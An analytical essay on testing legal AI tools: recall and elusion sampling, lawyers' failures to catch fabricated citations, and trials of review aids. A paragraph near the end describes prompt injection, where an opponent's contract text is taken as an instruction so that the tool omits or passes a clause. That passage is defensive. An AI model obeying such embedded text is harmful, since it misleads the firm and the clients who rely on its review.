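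The company will soon know about the 490 false alarms, because somebody has to review each contract and find nothing wrong. A reviewer who does this often enough may start to dismiss real breaches as well. Nobody reviews the 20 bad contracts that the tool cleared along with 9,310 good ones, unless the company checks a random sample of the cleared contracts (an elusion test). Otherwise, the company learns of a bad contract only when a customer relies on the forbidden term or a regulator asks about it, and by then it may be liable.

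The company can also work out the tool's precision from its ordinary work by counting how many of the 670 flags were right, but it cannot work out the recall this way because it does not know about the 20 contracts the tool missed. This probably affects how tools develop. Customers see false alarms every day and complain about them, so a vendor that makes its tool less sensitive will get fewer complaints even if the tool misses more.

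Many tools let the user or vendor adjust this sensitivity by changing the score that triggers a flag. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Bad contracts flagged | Clean contracts flagged | Precision | Bad contracts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 98 | 60% | 50 |
| Medium | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Low | 194 | 1,470 | 12% | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium means reading 422 more contracts to find 30 more breaches, or 14 contracts per breach. Lowering it from medium to low means reading another 994 to find 14 more, or 71 per breach. At 20 minutes a contract, finding each of those last 14 breaches takes nearly 24 hours. That is probably too long for a clause the company would merely prefer to avoid, but may be worthwhile for one that could cost it millions. Whoever bears the loss should choose the threshold, so a vendor should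 not set it without asking them.

Huyut draws a similar conclusion about sanctions alerts. People usually review the alerts a model passes on to them, but the serious mistakes are among those it clears, so people should check a sample of the cleared alerts. From July 2027, EU money-laundering rules will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept or refuse a customer. Huyut points out that if a model clears most alerts and people see only the rest, there is less human involvement in the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

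### Screening everything or reading a sample

Suppose the company has enough lawyers to read 670 contracts. If they make no mistakes, they will find 180 bad contracts by reading the 670 that the tool flagged, but only about 13 by reading 670 at random. Imperfect screening is therefore much better than random reading for finding and fixing bad contracts, and it would still be better if the tool's recall were only 50%.

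A random sample is better for estimating how many contracts are bad. After finding 13 bad contracts in a sample of 670, the company could estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 are bad, with a likely range of about 110 to 330. Screening alone shows that at least 180 are bad, but not how many more there are.

Reading contracts at random can also reveal a pattern in the tool's mistakes. The 20 missed contracts may well have something in common, like the Turkish spellings in Huyut's test. Perhaps they all came from a business the company bought, and that business's lawyers worded the term differently. A random sample of 670 would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one of the 20. Once a lawyer has seen the wording, a word search could find the others.

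Lawyers who read whole contracts will also notice problems that nobody thought to put in the playbook. A screening tool that follows a fixed list of rules does not look for these problems, and models are weaker at this open-ended review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested models on Japanese contracts by asking them to list the risks in a clause and suggest changes. Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points on an expert-based checklist, and the open models covered between 17% and 27%.

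The best choice also depends on what the company can do about a breach. Where the law requires a check on every customer, a sample cannot replace screening. With only 40 contracts, the lawyers can read them all. If the forbidden term is common, a small sample may be enough. If 2,000 of the 10,000 contracts contained it, the lawyers would find about 20 examples in the first 100 they read. They would probably discover that the term came from an old template, and could then skip screening and write to every customer who had signed it.

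## Whether the reviewing lawyer catches the errors

The lawyer who reviews an AI tool's output is usually the last person who can catch inventions, misreadings or omissions before a client or a court relies on it. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A lawyer can do this and still believe they were diligent, because reading a fluent draft from start to finish feels like checking it.

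### Three checks, each harder than the last

Suppose a tool drafts a brief with 30 citations. A paralegal can check that the cited cases exist by typing each citation into a legal database. At a minute each, this takes half an hour, and every answer is yes or no.

Checking that each case supports the sentence citing it takes much longer than checking that the case exists. Somebody with legal training has to open the judgment, find the passage and decide whether the court held what the draft claims, only mentioned it, or rejected it. At ten minutes a case, thirty cases take five hours. A hurried reviewer who finds a real case on roughly the right subject may stop there.

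Omissions take longest to check for because the lawyer may have to reread the whole source, as with the admission on page 260 that the deposition summary left out. The lawyer also has to know the dispute well enough to see why the admission matters. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) write in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that improving such a summary currently takes "exhaustive cross-checking against the transcript".

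Even opposing lawyers, who have a strong reason to look for errors, may report few of them. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight places in a motion where the cited authority did not support the point, came from a jurisdiction whose law did not apply, or was misquoted. The other side's reply pointed out one, a quotation that did not appear in the cited opinion. Those lawyers may have noticed more errors and not mentioned them, and AI may not have caused the errors. Still, a false quotation is the easiest of these errors to prove, since anyone can search the opinion for the words.

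### The lawyer who ran the AI pilot

Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm in Wilmington, Delaware, and led its internal AI training. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he was also running a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. In January 2026 he used it to help draft and condense a brief in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

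Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) recounts in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that Rollo filed the brief on 22 January and that, five days later, the other side told the court the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, Rollo admitted using AI, blamed the failure to verify the citations on a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements.

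For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others, such as company directors) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but the principle does not appear in it.

Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check because it turned the quotation into a paraphrase. A reader can search a judgment for an exact quotation and learn in seconds that it is not there, but has to read through the judgment to find out whether the court said anything like the paraphrase.

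The other side wrote to the court again, listing the remaining errors and similar problems in another set of the plaintiffs' filings. Rollo replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", and complained that his opponents should have raised the matter with him first. By then he had received two specific warnings from people who had looked at the cases. In July, Will ordered him to explain in an affidavit why he had kept the false propositions, and whether he had personally read the cited opinions before filing the correction.

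Rollo and the firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In November, Brinsa reports, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but spared the firm. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 staff had completed its AI ethics training. She saw no point in ordering Rollo to take another course, since he had already completed several and taught colleagues.

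More training probably addresses the wrong problem in an incident like this, since Rollo knew that these tools invent things. Three people had some part in the checking, and any of them could have assumed that another had read the cases.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas also recounted how five lawyers' names appeared on filings with defective AI-generated citations that nobody had confirmed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules but did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute.

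The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a similar failure at one of the 100 largest US firms, which paid about $50,000 after a lawyer's filings were found to contain suspected AI fabrications. The firm had already updated its AI policy, and in September 2025 it added a separate cite-checking policy. This requires every lawyer to check whether the cases in a filing are still good law and whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say". The rule is better than many because it covers whether cases support the claims they are cited for, as well as whether they exist. But it also lets a lawyer confirm that a colleague has done the check, and Rollo had delegated his check too.

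### Two thousand cases and no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI invented. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 British cases by late October, some of them only suspected (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

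Nobody has a good count of all the filings that people prepared with AI, so these totals can't be turned into an error rate, though they are sometimes taken as a measure of how unreliable legal AI is. The 2,184 bad filings would be about 2% of the total if there were 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% if there were ten million.

The 2,184 figure also counts only errors that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about, so it could rise because judges have become more alert, even if lawyers were making fewer mistakes. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Most entries concern fake citations. A misleading summary of a client's lease would almost never appear, because no judge reads it.

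Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. A 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those caught were most often using chatbots. A firm deciding whether to buy a contract-review product can learn very little from the database about how often the product is wrong. The cases are more useful for showing how checks failed at firms that required them.

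### What experiments have found

Experiments are a better guide to how people work with these tools, though most of the participants in the main trials were law students. In the first randomised trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) gave 59 students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the work without knowing who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

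Schwarcz and another group of colleagues then tested newer tools on 127 students in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves sources before answering. The students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the six, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026).

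The same trial offers some evidence on checking, because the students could have removed invented material before handing in their work. Work done with Vincent AI contained such material about as often as work done without AI. Using o1-preview deepened the analysis but also introduced inventions, and the students evidently did not remove them all. Better tools have since replaced o1-preview, but the trial still shows that a person can hand in stronger work that contains more false statements, which an overall mark for quality may hide.

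In a trial with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) provided either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* and built their own tool around evidence that a reader can check.

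The tool helps a court decide whether a debt collector may win a case that the debtor has not defended. It checks the case documents, about 55 pages per case, against seven legal requirements, recommends an answer on each, and links every answer to highlighted quotations or tables in the documents. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. With it, they were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time.

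These are the most encouraging results so far for human review, and the tool's design probably explains much of them. The tool gives the reader a list of specific questions, such as whether the papers contain a sworn declaration by someone who knows the records. The reader can then make a series of small checks instead of an open-ended search for omissions. A lawyer can get some of the same benefit by writing down what a summary ought to cover before reading it.

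Unaided review is a weak baseline in these cases. The researchers audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had given judgment for the debt collector. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented judgment, and by another measure 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. The court's lawyers had about four minutes for each case. Trained research assistants took 14 minutes and still disagreed with each other in about one case in eight on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing.

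The students had more time than court staff do. A 26% cut to the research assistants' 14 minutes would still leave more than ten minutes per case, so staff with four minutes could not check everything the tool gave them and might rely on its recommendations more heavily than the students did. The average gain in accuracy includes both cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, so it does not measure the share of wrong recommendations that readers caught.

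There is little evidence on experienced lawyers. In one study that Worledge and colleagues cite, four software lawyers saved a lot of time by using a model to check licences, but the study did not measure the change in accuracy. Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust summaries more and edit them faster. More trust and faster editing are welcome if the summary is right, but experts who had become less careful would also show both.

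Research outside law suggests that reviewing lawyers may miss an AI tool's errors. In several studies that Worledge and colleagues review, explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations. Explanations that pointed to evidence, rather than describing the system's reasoning, could reduce the problem. Lawyers may behave differently, since finding fault with documents is much of their job. But an associate who asks a tool why it reached a conclusion will get a description of its reasoning, which is the less helpful kind of explanation.

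In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Coming across a fabrication may make people more careful, but the explanation could equally be that people who check more find more fabrications.

Lord Sales worried that lawyers who learn with AI will lack the judgment to check it. In one early test of this, four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, ran a trial with about 100 law students, which Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes. One group used AI to write a memo synthesising legal materials, while the other worked unaided. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions on the materials and applied them to a set of facts. The students who had used AI for the memo did better on this later work, as Schwarcz explained in the American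 Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. This is good evidence that using AI need not stop people understanding what they have just read. But Sales was concerned with the effect of years without that kind of reading, which a single set of exercises cannot measure.

### Tools that help with the checking

Farzi and colleagues designed a program to help with the hardest check, finding what a deposition summary leaves out. It works in several steps:

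- A language model goes through the transcript and lists its key facts, each with the page and line numbers.
- The model compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
- It also judges whether each citation in the summary is accurate and sufficient.
- The lawyer sees the summary beside the transcript, with gaps and weak citations highlighted, and decides what to change.

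In one example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the program marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who looked up the page and saw "$10 million" might well have accepted the citation.

The program is a prototype built on nine public transcripts, and the researchers did not report a trial with lawyers. Its main weakness is that a model writes the list of facts, so if the model overlooks the admission on page 260, the program will not report it as missing, and a lawyer may feel safer than before. A complete list of the facts missing from a two-page summary would also be very long, and the lawyer would still have to pick out the few that matter. The researchers want to let users mark certain facts as vital, which would help. Even a long list, if it has page references, is much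 quicker to read than the transcript would be to reread.

Automatic detectors check whether a source supports a statement. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven language models on 3,396 short statements about decisions of New York's highest court. A model had altered many true statements to make false ones, for example by reversing the outcome, crediting the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or adding a precedent that the decision never cited. The seven models received the full decision and one statement at a time, and had to answer whether the decision supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither.

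The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. Demir and Canbaz had also used it to collect their example statements, which may have helped it a little, but five of the other six models also scored 90% or more. Together, the models wrongly passed 4.3% of the statements that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. Invented precedents were the hardest errors to catch.

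Suppose a brief makes 100 statements about cited cases, and ten of them have no basis in the case. A detector performing at the models' average rates would flag eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two of the other 90. The check would take a few minutes and would probably have caught the *Perconti* error before Rollo filed his brief. But the choice of model matters, because the weakest of the seven, Llama 3.3 70B, passed nearly half of the statements that the decision did not address. Law firms often don't know which model their vendor uses for this check.

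Some of the errors would not trouble a lawyer. One decision said only that a driver had violated section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law. The test statement described the offence in plain English as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and most of the models accepted it. The description is legally correct, but Demir and Canbaz counted it as unsupported because those words do not appear in the decision.

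The models also tended to make different mistakes. All seven got the same statement wrong in only eight of 3,396 cases. Checking a draft with a second model from another company should therefore catch more errors than asking the first model again, though neither model would help with omissions.

### When checking cancels the saving

In the Los Angeles trial, the students were about a quarter faster even with their checking included. Yuvaraj's claim that checking cancels the saving can still be right for other work. For the brief with 30 citations, checking that the cases exist takes half an hour, and checking that they support the text takes five hours. If the lawyer could have researched and written the brief in six hours, the tool saves 30 minutes, and replacing one bad citation would use that up. If a detector let the lawyer read only the ten most doubtful or important cases, checking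 would take just over two hours and the tool would save nearly four, but the lawyer would be trusting the detector on whether the other 20 support the text.

Rereading the whole 300-page deposition takes five hours longer than looking up each statement in its summary, so it costs an extra £1,000 if the lawyer's time is worth £200 an hour. Its main benefit is the chance of finding an important omission. It is worth doing if

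chance of an important omission × chance that rereading finds it × loss it would cause > £1,000

The table shows how likely an important omission has to be before the full reading pays for itself.

| Loss from an important omission | If rereading finds 80% of them | If rereading finds 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 25% | 40% |
| £100,000 | 1.25% | 2% |
| £1,000,000 | 0.125% | 0.2% |

In a £5,000 dispute, the lawyer should reread the transcript only if at least one summary in four leaves out a fact that would decide the case. In a £1 million dispute, one in 800 is enough. Few of the facts that the 12 models left out of their lawsuit summaries would have decided a case, and newer models leave out fewer facts, but only a very good tool would omit a decisive fact from fewer than one summary in 800. Yuvaraj's demand for exhaustive checking therefore makes sense for large disputes. It makes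 very little sense for small ones, provided the client understands and accepts the risk of checking less.

The right-hand column is higher because a firm whose lawyers skim the transcript late at night pays the same £1,000 for a less valuable check. In a large dispute, the litigator will probably have to read the transcript anyway to prepare for trial, so the summary saves only some of the two hours a lawyer would have spent writing one.

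Checking uses up much less of the time saved when a tool screens many documents for one term. Reading the 1,000 customer contracts from the earlier example at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. The tool flags 60, and checking those clauses at five minutes each takes five hours. Reading a random 100 of the 940 contracts it cleared takes another 33 hours. The firm still saves about 295 hours, but the sample will more likely than not contain none of the five contracts the tool missed.

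## What a firm without model experts can test

A firm that cannot look inside a tool can still check a sample of its work. Litigators have done this for more than a decade with technology-assisted review, which uses trained classifiers to find the relevant documents each side in a lawsuit must disclose. When a company holds three million emails, its lawyers label a few thousand, and the software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. The lawyers can then read some of the emails it marked irrelevant to see what it missed, without knowing how the classifier works.

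### How courts came to accept a black box

The older method was to search for keywords, and lawyers greatly overestimated how well it worked. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Their precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was 79%. Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for high recall, which is the share of relevant documents that were found.

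In 2011, the same two researchers compared two kinds of technology-assisted review with review by hand. The Irish High Court later relied on the results, which Matthews (2016) quotes in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*. Review by hand had an average recall of 59% and precision of 32%, compared with 77% and 85% for the software-assisted reviews. The difference in recall could have been due to chance, but the difference in precision was far too large for that. Most of the other software methods in the same tests did worse than these two, so the experiment is not evidence for every product sold as technology-assisted review.

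The first US judge to approve the method was Andrew Peck. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), five women accused an advertising group of sex discrimination, and its subsidiary MSL had about three million emails to search. The plan worked like this:

- Senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or not, along with several thousand found by keyword and other means.
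- The software learned from the labels and scored every email from 0 to 100.
- In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more emails to see whether the software was still turning up new relevant ones.
- They would then read a random 2,399 of the emails that the software had discarded.

The last step is an elusion test. Peck had written before the case that he might care less about the science behind a vendor's "black box" than about its recall and precision. But he refused to decide in advance how many relevant emails the final sample could contain. He reasoned that one "hot" document might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. Both kinds count equally towards recall, so whoever runs an elusion test should read the relevant documents it finds as well as count them.

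In another case, in 2015, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016). The English High Court then endorsed the method in the *Pyrrho* case, which involved 3.1 million files. Matthews estimated that reading them all would cost at least several million pounds, while estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting. People would review samples of the files without seeing what the software had decided, until the number of corrections to its decisions fell within limits that the parties had agreed.

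The courts had more to go on than samples, however. In both cases the two sides had agreed to use the software. MSL promised to show its opponents every email it used for training or checking, including the irrelevant ones, unless legal privilege protected it. Both sides' vendors attended the hearings, which Peck found very helpful. So the judge didn't have to understand the model, but people in the room understood it, and the opponent had every reason to look for mistakes. A company that screens its own contracts has no opponent checking its work.

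### Reading what the tool cleared

In the earlier compliance example, a tool screened 10,000 contracts for a forbidden term. It flagged 670, of which 180 contained the term, and cleared the other 9,330. The company does not know that 20 of the cleared contracts also contain it. Suppose its lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 cleared contracts and find three with the term.

- Three in 1,500 is 0.2%, which suggests that the tool missed about 19 of the 9,330.
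- Another random sample might easily have contained one bad contract or six. Allowing for this, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 54 missed contracts.
- If the tool missed 54, its recall is 180 out of 234, or 77%. If it missed four, its recall is 180 out of 184, or 98%.

The best single estimate of recall is 90%, which is correct in this case. But the lawyers have spent 500 hours reading, at 20 minutes a contract, and still can't tell whether the tool is mediocre or excellent. This is because bad contracts are so rare among those the tool cleared that even a large sample contains only a handful. Lawyers who looked only for the forbidden term might need five minutes a contract, or 125 hours in all, but they would no longer notice other problems.

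*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size* is a two-part article from ACEDS, a membership body for e-discovery specialists. According to its second part, how many contracts a firm should read depends on how many relevant documents it has found, how many it has set aside, the lowest recall it would accept and the miss rate it expects. Many practitioners instead stick to a sample with 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error, whatever their data look like, according to the first part. The usual formula makes that about 385 documents. On 9,330 contracts, a 5% margin is 467 contracts, more than twice the number of bad contracts in the whole collection. The margin shrinks when the sample contains few bad contracts, but not by enough to make 385 a good choice here.

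If a firm checks a random sample of *n* contracts and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that the share of bad contracts in the pile is no higher than about 3/*n*. To see why, suppose a share *p* of the pile is bad. The chance that one random contract is good is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%, so a worse pile would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20.

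The table applies the rule to the 9,330 cleared contracts. It assumes that the sample contains no bad ones.

| Contracts read | Hours at 20 minutes each | Highest likely share of bad contracts | Highest likely number missed | Lowest likely recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 3% | 280 | 39% |
| 300 | 100 | 1% | 93 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 333 | 0.3% | 28 | 87% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.2% | 19 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 95% |

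A sample of 300 would come up clean about half the time even with 20 bad contracts in the pile. Likewise, if MSL's final sample of 2,399 emails had contained nothing relevant, a discard pile of three million could still have held about 3,750 relevant emails.

A firm that already knows of some bad contracts can test recall with much less work by running them through the tool and counting how many it flags. If the tool flags all 30 of 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on its miss rate, so its recall is probably at least 90%. That is almost as good a result as a clean sample of 1,500, and it takes an afternoon. But the firm knows about these 30 because somebody found them before, and they probably use ordinary wording. The tool may do worse on the contracts that people also tend to miss. It makes sense to use the 30 to reject poor tools before buying, and an elusion test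 to check the work of the one the firm chooses.

### A recall of 100% that was really 64%

An elusion test samples only the documents that the tool set aside, so it can't detect mistakes that people made in reviewing the others. Suppose tired reviewers wrongly dismissed 20 of the 180 bad contracts that the tool flagged. The company would then have found 160 of the 200, or 80%. But its estimate from an elusion test would be 160 of about 179, or 89%, because the test leaves out the 20 that the reviewers dismissed.

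Mistakes like this can be large. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, of 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. In one review, 24 people used Relativity Active Learning, which learns from reviewers' decisions and uses them to choose which documents they should read next. An elusion test found nothing relevant among the discarded documents, so the product reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document. Measured that way, recall was 64%. The study's explanation, quoted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, is that the reviewers had seen relevant documents and marked them as irrelevant. Relativity's generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection.

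The same article reports a 2024 comparison by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues. In five instances, an estimate based on an elusion test alone overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst instance, that estimate was 91%, while a sample of all the documents gave 55%.

Courts have begun to require the fuller test. Judges in the litigation against Uber and over insulin prices rejected proposals to sample only the discarded documents. eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that the judge in the insulin case feared that leaving out documents that had gone through quality control would make the recall figure opaque and possibly unreliable. Like Peck, she declined to set a stopping point in advance. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises claimants, who benefit from stricter tests, but his argument is mostly arithmetic and has no obvious flaw.

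A firm can fix the problem without knowing anything about models by having a second lawyer reread, say, 100 of the 510 flagged contracts that the first reviewers dismissed. It helps to mix in some that they accepted and some that the tool cleared, because a reviewer who knows that colleagues rejected the whole sample may expect to find nothing. Some products make the fuller test easy to run. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes a choice between "Elusion Only", which samples the discards, and "Elusion with Recall", which samples the whole project, but the user still has to know why the choice matters.

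### Where sampling stops helping

Summaries are harder to test than flags because they have no single right answer. Two good lawyers will choose different facts from the same transcript. A firm can partly get around this by using finished cases, where it knows which facts mattered. It can have the tool summarise 20 old depositions and count how many summaries leave out a fact that decided the case.

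Twenty clean summaries would rule out a very bad tool, but they would not come close to showing that a lawyer can stop reading transcripts in a large dispute. On the earlier figures, rereading the transcript in a £1 million case is worth the cost unless the tool leaves out a decisive fact in fewer than one summary in 800. By the 3/*n* rule, the firm would need 2,400 summaries with no such omission to be confident that the rate is that low. No firm is likely to have 2,400 finished cases whose decisive facts it has written down, so a firm's own trial cannot settle whether to reread transcripts in the biggest matters.

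New work may also differ from the work in the sample. Matthews noted that lawyers had to train the disclosure software afresh for every case, and they checked it on the documents from that case. The test therefore covered exactly the work the court cared about. By contrast, a firm that buys a year's subscription to a contract tool wants to know how the tool will handle contracts that nobody has sent it yet. A good result on last year's supply agreements is decent evidence about this year's, but weak evidence about ship charters. The firm can repeat the test whenever it takes on a new type of document, though a small firm may have only five examples of each type.

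The vendor may also change the model after the test, with or without notice. A result from January may not hold in March if the vendor switched to a newer model in February, and newer models can be worse in some respects. The firm should therefore keep the test documents and run them again every month or so. This takes little time, because the tool finishes in minutes and somebody has to read only the answers that have changed. Some answers will change even if the vendor has altered nothing, as they did in the playbook study, so the firm should run each document several times before concluding that a new model is responsible.

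Sampling does not protect against a document written to mislead the tool. A language model takes in the lawyer's request and the document as one run of text, and does not reliably separate the two. It may therefore treat text in the other side's draft as an instruction, and the tool may then leave something out of its summary or pass a clause it should have flagged. The classifiers that courts approved do not have this weakness, because they score documents and don't follow instructions.

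The chance of this depends on what an opponent decides to do, so a clean result on 1,000 honest contracts doesn't show how the tool will handle a dishonest one. Compliance screening is especially exposed, since the author of the document is often the party that wants it to pass. Testing the tool's resistance properly takes a specialist, but the firm can ask the vendor what it has done about the problem, and can stop the tool from approving contracts or sending emails by itself after it has processed an outside document. If the document is important and its author has a reason to mislead, a lawyer should read it.

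### What expertise adds

Many of these tests need patience more than technical skill. But Parnham and colleagues thought data science was necessary for the review stage of their workflow, which includes adjusting the data or the algorithm if the results look wrong. Although a firm that has bought a finished product can't adjust the algorithm, somebody with technical knowledge can often tell whether the fault lies in the model, the search, the file conversion or the firm's own playbook. The firm can change only the playbook, and rewriting it would waste time if the problem is that the software can't read scanned pages.

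Lawyers naturally choose typical contracts for a test set. A specialist would add a scan, a contract with a crossed-out clause, one with the forbidden term in a schedule on the last page, and several that are clean but look suspicious. The specialist would also hold some contracts back. A firm that rewrites its playbook until the tool gets all 50 test contracts right has learned only that the tool works on those 50. If it tunes the playbook on 25 and then tries the other 25 once, the second result is much better evidence of how the tool will handle new contracts.

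Lawyers can easily miss that the software has cut a file short, but they can test for it fairly easily. A lawyer can add a harmless invented fact, such as a delivery address in Leeds, to the last page of a long test document and ask the tool for it. A wrong answer shows that something has failed. A specialist is more likely to recognise that the software drops everything after a certain length, and to work out which earlier summaries have the same problem.

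Comparing two versions of a model requires checking which contracts each one missed, as well as how many. Suppose the old version flagged 46 of 50 known bad contracts and the new one flags 47. The new version may have caught all four that the old one missed while missing three that the old one caught, and all three may be scans. Someone who compares only the totals will not notice that the firm has lost its check on scanned contracts. Comparing the results contract by contract depends more on habit than engineering, and a lawyer who has seen it done once could do it the next time.

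Buyers probably need the most help with vendors' test results. A recall figure often covers only one stage, and Grossman and Cormack point out that recall multiplies across stages. If a keyword search, the software and the human reviewers each find 85% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds only 61%. A contract tool that uses retrieval has similar stages. A vendor might truthfully report that its model finds 95% of the forbidden terms in the passages it receives, but not mention that the search retrieves only 80% of the right passages. The product would then find 76% of the forbidden terms.

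A test may use the wrong measure. In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked at 140 papers on language models in law. They found that researchers often used measures that did not suit the task, such as accuracy scores for generated text, and paid too little attention to how lawyers would use the tools at work. Since academics make these mistakes, buyers should expect them in vendors' marketing too. Even specialists can misread a result. At one point Forrest's article credits the 64% recall in the Redgrave study to the generative AI tool, although the passage he quotes clearly attributes it to the human team.

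There is less evidence on whether firms with technical staff make fewer mistakes. The solicitors in the Oxford survey who worked with specialists used AI more, but the comparison did not cover how often they or their tools were wrong. Over the previous three years, 42% of the solicitors at law firms had received training in their employer's software packages and only 3% in data analytics, though 71% wanted data analytics training over the next three years. These figures date from 2020, and firms have since trained many people to use generative AI. But a course on how to use a product, or on the ethics of using it, does not teach anyone to draw a sample. The Delaware lawyer who filed false statements of law had taken several AI courses and taught others.

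The recall figures from disclosure are better evidence that expertise matters. The teams in those comparisons used a standard test from a leading product and still overestimated recall by up to 36 points. They lacked an understanding of sampling, which is much easier to learn or hire than an understanding of how models work. Legal knowledge mattered as much. An expert on the subject of the documents provided the reference answers in the Redgrave study, and Matthews thought a single senior lawyer who had mastered the case should label the training sample. A firm with one good lawyer and one person who is comfortable with statistics can therefore do most of the useful testing. It would still need outside help with misleading documents and with finding the causes of strange results.

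### Whether firms can share the testing

The experiment that persuaded the courts came out of a yearly exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 2006 to 2011. Teams searched the same documents for the same things, and the institute scored them against the same answers. Two methods beat review by hand while most of the others did not, and no law firm could have learned this on its own.

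According to Grossman and Cormack, many vendors then relabelled their existing products as technology-assisted review and cited the results as evidence for them. Lawyers who bought these products were often disappointed. In 2020 no recognised body set standards for such tools or certified them, and Grossman and Cormack told practitioners to vet tools themselves. A shared test is useful to a buyer only if it covers a named product and version, and if somebody repeats it when the version changes.

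Associations have so far offered guidance. ILTA, whose survey of law firms was cited earlier, has published guidance on generative AI in disclosure, and an English working group is considering a best-practice guide, the Law Gazette reports. Guidance can help a small firm avoid sampling only the discards, but it doesn't identify which product to buy.

Courts have not settled the matter either. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) noted at the start of the year that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents to disclose. Lawyers still argue about the older tools. According to the *Joint Status Report* (2026) in a US case involving the company Zelis, the two sides filed competing plans in June 2026. They disagreed about whether to use an early form of technology-assisted review, how to check the search terms and how to check the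 review itself. Litigators still can't agree on a test 14 years after *Da Silva Moore*, so an association would struggle to write one test that covers every contract tool.

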